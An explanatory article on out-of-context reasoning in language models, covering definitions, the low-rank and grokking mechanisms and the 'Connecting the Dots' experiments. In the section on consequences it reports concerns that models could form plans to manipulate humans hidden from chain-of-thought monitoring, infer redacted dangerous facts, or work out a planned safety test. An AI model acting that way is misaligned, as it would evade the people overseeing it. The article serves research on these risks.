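# Out-of-context reasoning during training: do language models derive new facts from what they learn?

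## What is out-of-context reasoning, and when could it take place?

Out-of-context reasoning occurs when a language model reaches a conclusion that takes some reasoning, although neither the premises nor the steps appear in the question or the answer. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Suppose one document in the model's training text gives a singer's year of birth, and another lists the Nobel laureates by year. If the model can name a laureate from the singer's birth year without first writing out the year, it has combined information from the two documents. It may have done this when it was asked the question, or earlier, during training. If it happened during training, the model learned a fact that no document stated.

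### How a language model learns and answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high probability and "soup" almost none. To write an answer, the program running the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

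The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. They start out random, and training is the business of adjusting them. The training program runs the model on a piece of real text, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and computes the loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right token. A confident correct prediction (p = 0.9) costs about 0.1, and a bad miss (p = 0.01) costs about 4.6. Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves each weight a little that way:

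new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. Each such adjustment is called a gradient update, and training consists of a very long sequence of them. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the next token of the training text. No step is designed to produce conclusions, so if conclusions do form in the weights, they form as a by-product of fitting the text.

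The weights are arranged in a fixed stack of processing steps called layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes the result to the layer above. These temporary numbers are called activations. A forward pass is one run through the stack, from bottom to top, that ends in a prediction for a single next token. Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is.

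Developers usually train language models in stages. Pretraining uses a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and most of what a model can recall comes from this stage. Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on a small, chosen dataset, using the same kind of gradient update. Experimenters like fine-tuning because it lets them teach a model facts they have just made up, which cannot have been in its pretraining data.

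A model's weights normally don't change after training. Its context window contains the prompt, which is the text a user supplies, and whatever the model has written so far. A model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, points out that this happens without any gradient updates. A model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Each written step becomes input for the next forward pass, so a long derivation can spread over many passes, and people can read it as the model writes it.

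### A definition with moving borders

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Owain Evans of Truthful AI (2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning is not present in the context window. The reasoning can be logical deduction or inference from many observations to a probable pattern. He illustrates this with the question "Who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year that Taylor Swift ...", which is called a two-hop question because it combines two fact lookups. A model that may use a chain of thought writes that Swift was born in 1989, that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year, and that the answer is therefore Cela. If we instead tell the model to answer immediately and it outputs only "Camilo José Cela", the answer still depends on the year 1989, which the model never wrote.

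A correct answer does not prove that the model reasoned, since a web page may have paired Swift with Cela and the model may have memorised the pairing. Evans says that researchers often do not know for sure, so they look for examples that seem very unlikely to be memorised. Choosing such examples takes much more judgement with facts about celebrities than with facts that an experimenter has just invented.

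The original term was "out-of-context learning", which does not imply that the model reasons. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a random string of characters. Separate training documents stated which string stood for whom, for instance that "xyz" was Cleopatra. The fine-tuned model did better on new questions about a string when the training data had included a correct definition of it. The researchers chose the name partly to stress that the definition influences an answer without appearing alongside the question, and partly to distinguish the effect from in-context learning.

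Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, borrowed "out-of-context" from the Cambridge group and added "reasoning". They used the term for the ability to recall facts learned in training and use them at test time, even though the prompt is not directly related to them. In their running example, a model is trained on one document stating that a company named Latent AI makes a chatbot named Pangolin, and another stating that Pangolin answers in German. The model is then asked how Latent AI's assistant would reply to "What's the weather like today?" It should reply in German, although the prompt mentions neither Pangolin nor German.

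Berglund and colleagues call the more demanding cases "sophisticated" out-of-context reasoning. A model does this if a training document d influences its output on a prompt x, where d and x are related in a non-obvious way that takes a sophisticated semantic understanding of both to grasp. They admit that they do not define such understanding rigorously, and that essentially all reasoning by language models fits the description to some degree. The definition is therefore adequate for pointing to the phenomenon but not much use for counting instances of it.

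Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, define *inductive* out-of-context reasoning using a hidden value z, such as the identity of an unnamed city. Each training document gives only indirect evidence about z, such as the distance from the unnamed city to one known city. The test questions also depend on z, but they differ in form from the training documents, and the prompt includes none of those documents. The experimenters choose questions that a model can answer well only if it has learned z from the training data.

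When Treutlein and colleagues presented the work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, one commenter objected to the word "reasoning". The commenter argued that training may just attach a new name to a concept the model could already represent, and that if this is reasoning, a model reasons every time it outputs a token.

Later papers have extended the term. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) define it as the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, including concepts with no causal link. A model that learns where Raul lives may correctly conclude that he speaks French. If the training text also paired places with programming languages, the model may conclude by the same process that Raul codes in Java, even though where he lives is no evidence of that. Both inferences count as out-of-context reasoning under this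 definition. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) also applies the term to a model that describes its own code as insecure after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to models that become generally misaligned after training on bad behaviour in one narrow field.

The narrow sense is the useful one for asking *where* the reasoning happens. It requires a conclusion that follows from premises and wasn't worked out in the prompt or the written answer, which leaves two places where the reasoning could happen.

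### Worked out when asked, or worked out beforehand

Evans (2023) gave an example in logical symbols in a December talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*. One training document states A, another states that A implies B, and a third states that B implies C. The model learns all three well enough to reproduce them. It is then asked "Is C true?", with no premises in the prompt and no chain of thought allowed. Evans described two broad mechanisms that could explain a correct answer of yes, and added that they can work in combination.

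On one account, called answer-time composition here, the model retrieves the premises from memory after receiving the question and combines them inside the network. For example, when asked whether C is true, it recalls that A is true, that B follows from A, and that C follows from B, and so answers yes. The intermediate results exist only as activations and do not appear in the output, and answering does not change the weights.

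On the other account, the model combined the facts during training, before anyone asked about them. The updates that fit the three documents also changed the weights so that the model could look up "C is true" directly. Evans called this "precomputing", or "amortized reasoning", meaning that the model does the work of inference in advance and can reuse the result many times. We will call it training-time derivation. With three premises, the model's outward behavior looks the same on both accounts.

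The two possibilities predict different results when the chain of premises is long. For example, a model could be trained on the premises A(1), A(1) implies A(2), A(2) implies A(3), and so on to A(n), each in its own document, and then asked whether A(n) is true. Evans thought it very unlikely that a model could retrieve about 100 premises one after another when asked. He agreed with an audience member's suggestion that the obstacle is the model's limited number of layers. Each lookup uses some of them, and if the first fact becomes available only halfway through, there are probably too few layers left for many more lookups.

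Training does not have the same ceiling. It consists of many updates, and each could in principle build on earlier ones. Evans's slides, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, show this as a growing store labelled "Model's derived knowledge". Training first combines "A(1) implies A(2)" with "A(2) implies A(3)" to get "A(1) implies A(3)". Further combinations lead to "A(1) implies A(n)" and, since A(1) is a premise, to A(n). The model can then answer a question about the hundredth statement with one lookup, the same as for the first.

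The only reason for proposing training-time derivation for long chains of reasoning is a conditional argument. If a model could answer a question that needs such a chain without writing anything down, it probably did the reasoning in advance, during training. Evans did not claim that any model could do this, and he presented both mechanisms as possibilities.

The proposal also has a gap, which the audience quickly noticed. A large body of text implies far more facts than anyone will ever ask about, and the proposal doesn't explain which of them training would derive. Evans answered that some additional signal might have to direct training towards particular facts, but he left open what that signal could be when the loss rewards only next-token prediction. He suggested testing whether a model had derived a fact by comparing a model trained only on the premises with one also trained on the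 conclusion.

By 2026 Evans had become more guarded about where the reasoning takes place. He assumes that for the Nobel question it happens in the forward pass. Only for certain cases of inductive reasoning does he place any of it in training, where "some aspect of the reasoning could be said to take place" as the model learns a way to compress the data. He does not mention the three-premise and hundred-premise chains in that account.

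### What would follow if it were strong, or weak

In the talk, Evans discussed the consequences of out-of-context reasoning as a whole, without separating them by mechanism. Some of them, such as the accumulation of derived knowledge, require the model to derive facts during training. A model that works out an answer only when asked doesn't retain it, because its weights don't change, so it has to repeat the work for the next user who asks.

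If training-time derivation works well and improves as models grow, models could accumulate useful new knowledge during pretraining, with no written reasoning and no extra computation when they answer. Pretraining uses a massive amount of computation, and Evans remarked that nobody would be able to track how the knowledge was growing. He also raised the possibility that plans and strategies, including plans for manipulating humans, could form in the same hidden way.

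Deleting dangerous material from the training text would protect less than it appears to. Developers might remove every instruction for building a weapon but leave in the science and engineering from which a model could derive them. They might remove all mention of a planned safety test, and the model might still infer what the test would look like. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of biological pathogens, where descriptions of standard laboratory protocols could contain implicit evidence about a fact that someone had redacted everywhere.

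In the 2024 interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans compared the crudest form of such filtering to crossing out lines in classified papers. Hundreds of thousands of crossed-out lines, each with the surrounding text intact, might together reveal a lot, even though a single one reveals little. He was less concerned about a model that could guess a missing line when asked than about one that would "come out of its training just knowing this dangerous fact" and could use it in making plans. He also said that deleting whole documents might make the inference a lot harder, and that models at the time were not close to making such inferences.

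Now suppose that out-of-context reasoning is weak and that larger models are hardly better at it. Models would then be limited to the human knowledge in their training text plus whatever they can derive in writing. Evans's slides summarize this as "No knowledge without verbal reasoning!" Because new knowledge would first appear in writing, a person or another model reading the chain of thought could stop a model that began to plan a weapon. Developers could still train models on written conclusions, and they would have a record of where each one came from. Filtering might be extremely effective. The weakness might also push companies away from language models towards a design that lacks it.

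Weak derivation during training would not be enough to guarantee all of this. A model that derives nothing in training may still combine two stored facts in a forward pass when someone asks a question, which also leaves no written record. The slogan holds only if both mechanisms are weak. A model's fixed number of layers limits how much reasoning it can do in one pass, but still allows some.

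## How could compressing training text produce answers the text never states?

Many settings of a network's weights can predict the same training text equally well but give different answers to questions the text leaves open. Suppose the text states that Ann lives in Paris, Ann speaks French, and Ben lives in Paris. If a network stores these as three separate facts, it has no answer when asked which language Ben speaks. It could instead store a link between living in Paris and speaking French, which gives an answer for Ben. Both arrangements can fit the text perfectly, but if training tends to end at the second, more compact one, the model will answer that Ben speaks French even though the text never states it.

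Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias because it comes from how training moves through the possible weights, even though the loss has no term for it. "Compression" is a loose word for the result, since it can mean smaller weights, fewer independent patterns or fewer stored facts. The most compressed solution by one of these measures isn't always the most compressed by another.

### Filling in the missing cell of a table

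The three sentences about Ann and Ben fit into a small table. A 1 means the network gives the statement a high score, a 0 means it gives no score, and x marks the cell that the text does not fill in.

| | lives in Paris | speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | x |

Singular value decomposition splits any table of numbers into basic patterns that add up to the table. In each pattern, every row and every column has a number, and each cell is proportional to its row's number times its column's number. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value. The table's rank is the number of patterns with a strength above zero, and its nuclear norm is the sum of the strengths. If x = 1, the table needs only one pattern, in which every row and column has the number 1. Its strength is 2, so the nuclear norm is also 2. If x = 0, the table needs two patterns, with strengths of about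 1.62 and 0.62, and the nuclear norm is √5, or about 2.24.

A formula for 2×2 tables covers every other value of x:

(nuclear norm)² = sum of squared entries + 2 × |determinant| = 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|

Up to x = 1, this equals (x − 1)² + 4, which falls as x approaches 1. Above x = 1, it equals (x + 1)², which rises. The nuclear norm is therefore smallest when the missing cell is 1, and a 1 there means that Ben speaks French.

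The Frobenius norm, another measure of size, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here it is √(3 + x²), which is smallest at x = 0, so training that made this norm small would instead leave Ben's cell empty.

Huang and colleagues argue that gradient descent favours a small nuclear norm because of how a transformer stores its table. Nearly all language models are transformers, which use a step called attention to copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The information passes through two grids of weights, first the value matrix W_V and then the output matrix W_O. In effect, W_V holds a list of numbers for each person and W_O holds a list for each possible answer. The network scores an answer by multiplying the person's list by the answer's list entry by entry and adding up the results. Theorists often merge the two matrices into one, W_OV, to simplify the mathematics.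 The merged network can represent exactly the same tables, but training leads it to different ones.

The difference appears after the network fits its training data. Larger weights make the right answers more confident, so the loss can still fall and the weights keep growing. Over a long run, gradient descent tends towards the proportions that give every correct answer a fixed lead over the wrong ones with the smallest total of squared weights. For a merged matrix, a small total of squared weights is a small Frobenius norm. For separate matrices, a known identity turns the total into the nuclear norm of their product W:

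nuclear norm of W = smallest value of ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²) over all pairs with W_O W_Vᵀ = W

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With x = 1, one number each for Ann, Ben, Paris and French is enough to produce the table. All four can be 1, so the total is ½ × 4 = 2. With x = 0, one number each is not enough. Both entries in Ann's row are 1, so Paris and French must have the same number, but then the two entries in Ben's row would also be equal, and they should be 1 and 0. Longer lists of numbers can produce this table, but their total is at least √5 ≈ 2.24.

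The task in the paper has several cities, each with its own language. The training data gives everyone's city but states the language of only some people. Let m_train be the number of people per city whose language the data states, and m_test the number whose language it omits. In the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the correct but unstated language leads every wrong answer by at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1)

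on a scale where a stated fact has a lead of at least 1. In the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, its lead over the other languages is exactly 0. With 4 stated and 16 unstated languages per city, the bound is 0.5. A single stated example per city makes it positive, and with no examples it guarantees nothing.

Huang and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer. The training data covered 80 people in 20 groups of four and included the second fact for only one person in each group. Both versions of the network fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with separate matrices predicted the 60 missing facts.

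The proof is incomplete for separate matrices, the case that matters most. It shows that training the merged matrix leads toward the true minimum, but for separate matrices it shows only that training leads toward a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, which need not be the minimum. The bound on the unstated facts describes the true minimum, so it may not apply to the point that training reaches. The proof also holds the attention pattern fixed. When the researchers let attention train as well, they proved that the merged version fails but left the analysis of separate matrices to future work. The small experiment is therefore an important part of the evidence.

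Researchers also dispute whether the nuclear norm is the right measure. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) studies matrix completion, where a program sees some cells of a table and has to fill in the rest. It proves that for some tables, with a probability of at least one half, gradient descent on multiplied matrices drives every norm towards infinity while the rank essentially falls towards its minimum. For example, a table with the cells x, 1, 1 and 0 has its smallest nuclear norm at x = 0, but as x grows, one pattern increasingly dominates the other and the table gets closer to rank 1. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) concludes that minimising rank may be the more useful description. The choice doesn't affect the Ann and Ben example, where x = 1 gives both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm.

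### The same bias fills in facts that do not follow

This mathematics does not depend on what the columns mean, so a model would just as readily conclude from where Raul lives that he codes in Java. Huang and colleagues use this to explain some hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as facts.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning five open language models on facts about 100 invented people, divided into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a first fact, such as a city, but the training data stated the matching second fact, such as a language, for only four of them. For the other 16, the researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability the model assigned to each, with 0 as the top rank. One set of pairings was true (Paris with French). Another reshuffled the languages, so that Paris went with Mandarin, and three more paired unrelated things, such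 as sports and kinds of music. The table gives the average rank of the answer that fits the pairing, where a lower rank means a stronger association.

| Model | City and true language | City and shuffled language | Country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
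| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The first column is the weakest evidence, although its results look the most impressive, because these models had almost certainly learned in pretraining that people in Paris speak French. They could do well without forming any new association. The other columns test whether fine-tuning created a link. A model that had learned only that the answer should be a colour, and guessed among the five colours, would average 2.0. Of the 20 results for false or unrelated pairings, 17 are better than that, and ten are below 1.0. Qwen-2-7B failed on two of the pairings and Mistral on one. The researchers tried six learning rates for each case and reported the one with the best test result, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should.

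A second test used real people from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. The researchers randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports and stated the sport for half of the people. The correct sport's average rank, counting from 0, ranged from 0.68 for Gemma to 3.30 for Qwen, where guessing would give 4.5. Llama's result varied too much between runs to support much of a conclusion. The models pick up arbitrary associations from a few examples, though less reliably than the one-layer theory would suggest.

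A bias towards simple structure is therefore no guide to truth. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports a similar result for transformers trained on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, against 50% for a model that only copied the frequencies. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got 48.8%, so it had no advantage. An earlier version of the paper offered compression as the cause, but Krestnikov has since withdrawn the evidence for that because better measurements showed no preference that grew with the complexity of the false rule. The experiments don't test whether models derive unstated facts, but they show that a plausible explanation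 based on compression can fail when measured.

### Storing a rule instead of its results

Compression can also apply to how a model reaches its answers. A model that has seen thousands of two-hop facts, each of which follows from two single facts, could memorise every one, or it could memorise the single facts and learn how to chain them. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) built an experiment in which a network could do either.

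The training data described 2,000 artificial entities, with 20 facts about each, using 200 kinds of relation. These 40,000 directly stated facts are called atomic facts. An inferred fact follows from two of them. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but does not appear in the question "When was Barack's wife born?"

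The training data contained all 40,000 atomic facts. The researchers reserved 5% of them, about 2,000, to appear only in atomic form. They combined the other 38,000 into inferred facts and added a random portion of these to the training data. In the main run, that portion was about 273,600 inferred facts, or 7.2 for each of the 38,000 atomic facts. The researchers could then test the network on two kinds of unseen question. In-distribution questions were new combinations of facts that had already appeared in other combinations, while out-of-distribution questions combined reserved facts, which had appeared in training only on their own.

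An eight-layer transformer, trained from scratch, fitted more than 99% of the training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions had never exceeded 9.2%. With further training, that accuracy kept climbing and came close to 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps as it took to fit the data. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is known as grokking. Accuracy on out-of-distribution questions did not improve, even after 2 million steps.

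To find out what had changed inside the network, Wang and colleagues used two techniques. The logit lens decodes a middle layer's activations as though they were the final output, which shows which entity they represent. Causal tracing replaces one activation with its counterpart from a run on a different question, to see whether the answer changes. A question consists of three tokens: the first entity, the first relation and the second relation. After grokking, the network answered it in this way:

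1. By layer 5, the lower layers have looked up the first fact and hold the bridge entity at the position of the first relation.
2. Over the same layers, the position of the second relation carries that relation upwards without using it yet.
3. Between layers 5 and 8, the upper layers combine the bridge entity with the second relation and look up the final answer.

The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 when grokking began, but it had very little influence on the answer. The network was probably linking each three-token question directly to a memorised answer. During grokking, the connection from the bridge entity to the answer grew much stronger, which suggests that the network had lacked the second lookup.

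### Why the rule wins in the end

The proposed explanation comes from Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. A circuit is an internal mechanism that turns an input into scores for the possible answers. Many training runs add a penalty called weight decay to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + α × ½‖θ‖²

Here θ is all the weights together, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The prediction loss pushes the scores up, and the penalty pushes the weights down. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. When two circuits both fit the data, training gradually strengthens the more efficient one and weakens the other. Grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn.

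Varma and colleagues built a simulation with these ingredients and then removed them one at a time. The simulated network never generalised when the general circuit was less efficient, and it generalised without a delay when both circuits formed at the same speed. The theory also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalise if it was trained further on a much smaller dataset, which would be easy to memorise. The researchers found this effect in real networks and called it "ungrokking".

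For the two-hop task, Wang and colleagues compared the circuits by counting the facts each must store. At a ratio of 7.2, a memorising circuit must store all 40,000 atomic facts and the 273,600 inferred ones, 313,600 in total. The general circuit stores the atomic facts in the lower layers and, in the upper layers, a second copy of those that serve as a second hop, for a total of at most 80,000. At a ratio of 18, the memorising circuit would have to store 724,000 facts, while the general circuit would still store at most 80,000. In a run at that ratio, the network reached 96.7% on unseen questions before it had finished fitting the training data, so there was hardly any delay before it generalised.

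The number of stored facts is only a stand-in for the size of the weights, but it accounts for several results. Stronger weight decay sped up grokking, while adding entities at a fixed ratio did not, which makes sense because both counts then grow together. Varma and colleagues emphasised the size of the dataset, but Wang and colleagues suggest that its composition matters instead.

The count also helps to explain the failure on reserved facts. No training example used a reserved fact as a second hop, so training did not push the network to store a copy in its upper layers. The lower layers can find the bridge entity, but the upper layers lack the fact needed for the second hop. When the researchers made the first four and last four layers share the same weights, the network began to answer out-of-distribution questions, though it learned to do so much more slowly than it learned to answer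 in-distribution ones.

### A stored conclusion or a stored procedure

Low-rank completion is a very small-scale example of deriving a fact during training, because it stores the conclusion in the weights. Ben's cell holds a positive score for French before anyone asks about him. Huang and colleagues point out that transformers need at least two attention layers for multi-hop reasoning in general, but the network in the theory has only one. One layer is enough here because the network can look up the conclusion in a single step.

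The weights of the two-hop circuit hold the two atomic facts and a way of joining them, but not the answer to an unseen question, so the network has to do both lookups each time someone asks. Training produced this ability, but the network composes the facts only when it answers. If the efficiency argument is right, grokking moves the network away from stored conclusions, since it first memorises the inferred facts and later computes them. Composing facts at answer time and deriving them during training can occur together, though. On a harder comparison task, Wang and colleagues found that a grokked network had also worked out attributes its training data never gave.

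A model's fixed number of layers limits how long a chain of reasoning it can follow, and only a stored conclusion would avoid that limit. But both experiments trained on many examples of the kind of conclusion they tested. The training data included the languages of some Parisians and the answers to hundreds of thousands of two-hop questions. The results therefore do not show that training could, as proposed, derive the hundredth statement in a chain from the premises alone.

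If grokking teaches a network a general procedure, the network should apply it to facts it learns later. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, using transformers whose layers share weights. They took networks that had already grokked the two-hop task and fine-tuned them on 2,000 new atomic facts, 8,000 old ones, and two-hop examples built from the old facts. When a new fact came first in a question, the network often found the bridge entity and completed the second hop straight away. When the new fact came second, the network still found the bridge entity but couldn't produce the answer without another long period of grokking or many more examples that combined the new facts.

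The failure is harder to explain in these networks than in Wang and colleagues' original network. Their layers share weights, so the failure cannot be due only to the upper layers lacking a copy of the facts. These networks had learned something less general than "look up one fact, then look up the next".

He and colleagues also question how much the long training before grokking contributes. They trained another network with examples that placed each reserved fact in both the first and second positions. By 300,000 steps, it answered through the bridge entity in the same way as a network that took about a million steps to grok, and it incorporated new facts equally well. In their account, the reasoning path forms early, and grokking slowly connects more of the memorised facts to it. When the extra examples placed reserved facts only in the second position, accuracy still rose late, as in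 grokking, but the correct bridge entity did not appear in the middle layers. A late jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to chain facts. He and colleagues caution that these results, which all come from networks with shared weights, may not apply to ordinary transformers.

### Is compression really the cause?

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where a network stores unstated relations even though doing so saves no space. The network was trained on facts about a graph in which many separate paths of equal length start at one central node. Each training example states only that two nodes are neighbours.

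A network represents each node by a list of numbers called an embedding, which works like a position in space. During training, the two ends of a path moved closer to each other than to the ends of other paths, even when the training data contained only neighbouring pairs. The network could have memorised those pairs with arbitrary positions. Instead, its weights came to reflect which nodes belong to the same path, a relation that no single example states.

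This makes questions about long chains much easier to answer. Finding which of the centre's neighbours leads to a given endpoint would take up to ten successive lookups through the stored pairs. With the nodes of each path clustered together, the network can pick the neighbour whose embedding is most like the endpoint's, in a single comparison. The researchers trained networks on the neighbouring pairs plus the correct first step for 75% of the paths, and tested them on the remaining paths. Accuracy was as high as 100% on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The networks still needed examples of the question, but no test path had appeared in full in their training data. The tasks are purely symbolic, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe the evidence from natural language as mixed so far.

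They connect the effect to Huang and colleagues' finding, since in both cases the network stores associations as products of lists of numbers. They reject several obvious explanations. The networks had room to memorise the pairs directly, since on small graphs they could do so with their embeddings frozen. The clustered arrangement isn't easier to find either, since on one small graph it took about 100 steps of gradient descent and plain memorisation took two. Nor is it a shorter description, because a graph of this shape has one link fewer than it has nodes, so a plain list of links is already compact.

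In a much simpler two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the clustering to a spectral bias, meaning that gradient descent tends to produce embeddings dominated by the graph's broad patterns. This bias arises from minimising the ordinary prediction loss, without weight decay or any limit on the number of patterns. The process resembles low-rank completion, but it doesn't depend on the result being a shorter description of the data. It is not yet known whether the same explanation holds for full transformers.

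## Can a model infer a hidden rule from scattered examples?

A language model can sometimes state a rule that appears in none of its training documents, after training on thousands of documents that each give one example of the rule. The main evidence comes from five experiments in *Connecting the Dots*. In each, the researchers fine-tuned a model on indirect clues to a hidden value, such as a city's identity, and then asked the model about that value without allowing a chain of thought. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 3 for one task.

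A model may say that "City 50337" is Paris only because Paris is famous, so a right answer alone is weak evidence that it inferred the city. For most questions, the researchers therefore compared how often the model gave the right answer with how often it gave the same answer for a different label. If it says "Paris" just as often for City 93524, its right answers don't show that it learned anything about City 50337. For some multiple-choice questions, the researchers used the model before fine-tuning as the baseline.

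### One function, from training to test

In the Functions task, the researchers gave each of 19 simple arithmetic functions a name made of six random letters. For example, qwyxbb was the function that subtracts 1. About half of the 96,000 training documents were a few lines of Python that called a function on one number, and the model had to predict the printed result. If the code called qwyxbb on 40, the correct prediction was 39. The model saw each function with each input between −99 and 98 about 13 times, but no document stated what the function does. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, with new function names for each copy.

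The researchers first asked the models for a Python definition of the function qwyxbb, then checked each answer by running it on a range of inputs. For "subtract 1", the models wrote a correct definition about 65% of the time. The average over all 19 functions was 43%, compared with a baseline of 3%. When choosing among five English descriptions, the models assigned 74% probability to the correct one, compared with a baseline of 20%.

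The next test asked the models to invert the function. For example, given qwyxbb(n) = −76, they had to name a possible n, which is −75. Across all functions, the models scored 60%, against a baseline of 11%, although training had always shown the input before the output. Models often fail to reverse a fact they have memorised in one direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models avoid this failure here because the functions are simple and they already learned how to invert functions in pretraining.

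The model did worst on composition, where the prompt applied one function to a number and passed the result to another function. The researchers found this too hard for the model without help, so they added training examples that composed, added or subtracted eight of the 19 functions. They then tested composition on the others, including "subtract 1", which had appeared only as single input-output pairs. The model could therefore compose functions it had learned only from pairs, but it had practised composing different ones. Even so, the gain was small. The paper's text reports results 6% above the baseline for composition and 20% above it for adding and subtracting functions. Its overview gives 23% against 8% for composition, possibly because that figure pools the two kinds of question.

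Results varied widely even between very similar functions. The models never correctly defined "add 5", though they did well on "subtract 1". They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, as if they had learned the type of function but not the constant. They also struggled with functions that combine two operations, such as 3x + 2. The functions' random names caused some of the errors. One name beginning with "py" led the model to answer with the text Python displays for a function object instead of describing what the function does.

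The researchers ran the task again with constants drawn from −1,000 to 1,000 to check whether the models had succeeded only because functions like x − 1 are so common in pretraining data. The models still did well, even on functions such as x + 883.

### Cities, coins and odd or even sums

The Locations task replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with labels such as City 50337. Most training documents gave the distance or compass direction between a hidden city and a known one. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, since a short distance would reveal the answer. They also added random errors of up to 200 km so that the distances wouldn't match any the model had memorised. But every document began with an instruction explaining that a GPS company had given real cities coded names, so the model only had to work out which city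 each label meant.

Fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time. When asked to choose a common local food from five options, four of them from neighbouring countries, they assigned the right one a 57% probability. They were worse at predicting distances to cities near the hidden one, probably because the training data had no such short distances. The hidden city's fame also had a large effect. When the city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could distinguish London from Paris but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city.

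In the Coins task, each document depended on a single flip of one of four coins. Two coins were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side with probability 0.7 in half of the runs and 0.8 in the other half. The researchers calculated that telling these two probabilities apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to pool evidence from over a hundred documents. In 122 flips, a biased coin would land on its favoured side about 85 times at 0.7 and 98 times at 0.8, and chance typically shifts each count by about five.

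Every fine-tuned model preferred the answer 0.8, whichever value was true, but the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of the preference to tell which data a model had seen in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. The information was in the weights, but a user asking the question would have got the same reply every time. GPT-3.5 could also say which side a coin favoured, but it could not tell biased coins from fair ones, a task GPT-4 did well.

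In the Parity Learning task, eight variables each had a hidden value of 0 or 1. Each training document showed only whether the sum of four to six of them, sometimes with repeats, was odd or even. One document rarely determines the value of any variable, but several together can. For example, if A + B is odd and A + B + C is even, then C must be 1. GPT-3.5 assigned the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

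The Functions, Locations, Coins and Parity Learning tasks all supply a label, which may give the model a place to store what it learns. Mixture of Functions has no label. In each run, the researchers picked two functions out of five, and every document showed three input-output pairs produced by one of the two. The documents didn't name the function or hint that there were two. The researchers then listed all five functions and asked the model which ones could have produced the numbers. An answer counted as correct only if it picked both functions and no others. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the numbers almost perfectly. It did poorly on this question, though better than the baseline.

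| Task | Training documents | What the score measures | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 25,225 | names the hidden city | 56% | much better |
| Functions | 96,000 | writes a correct definition | 43% | not trained, because of cost |
| Coins | 6,000, used four times | copies whose answers reveal the true bias | 22 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Parity Learning | 32,000 | probability given to the right value | 80% | better |
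| Mixture of Functions | 6,000 | picks exactly the right pair | poor, above baseline | better averaged over all questions |

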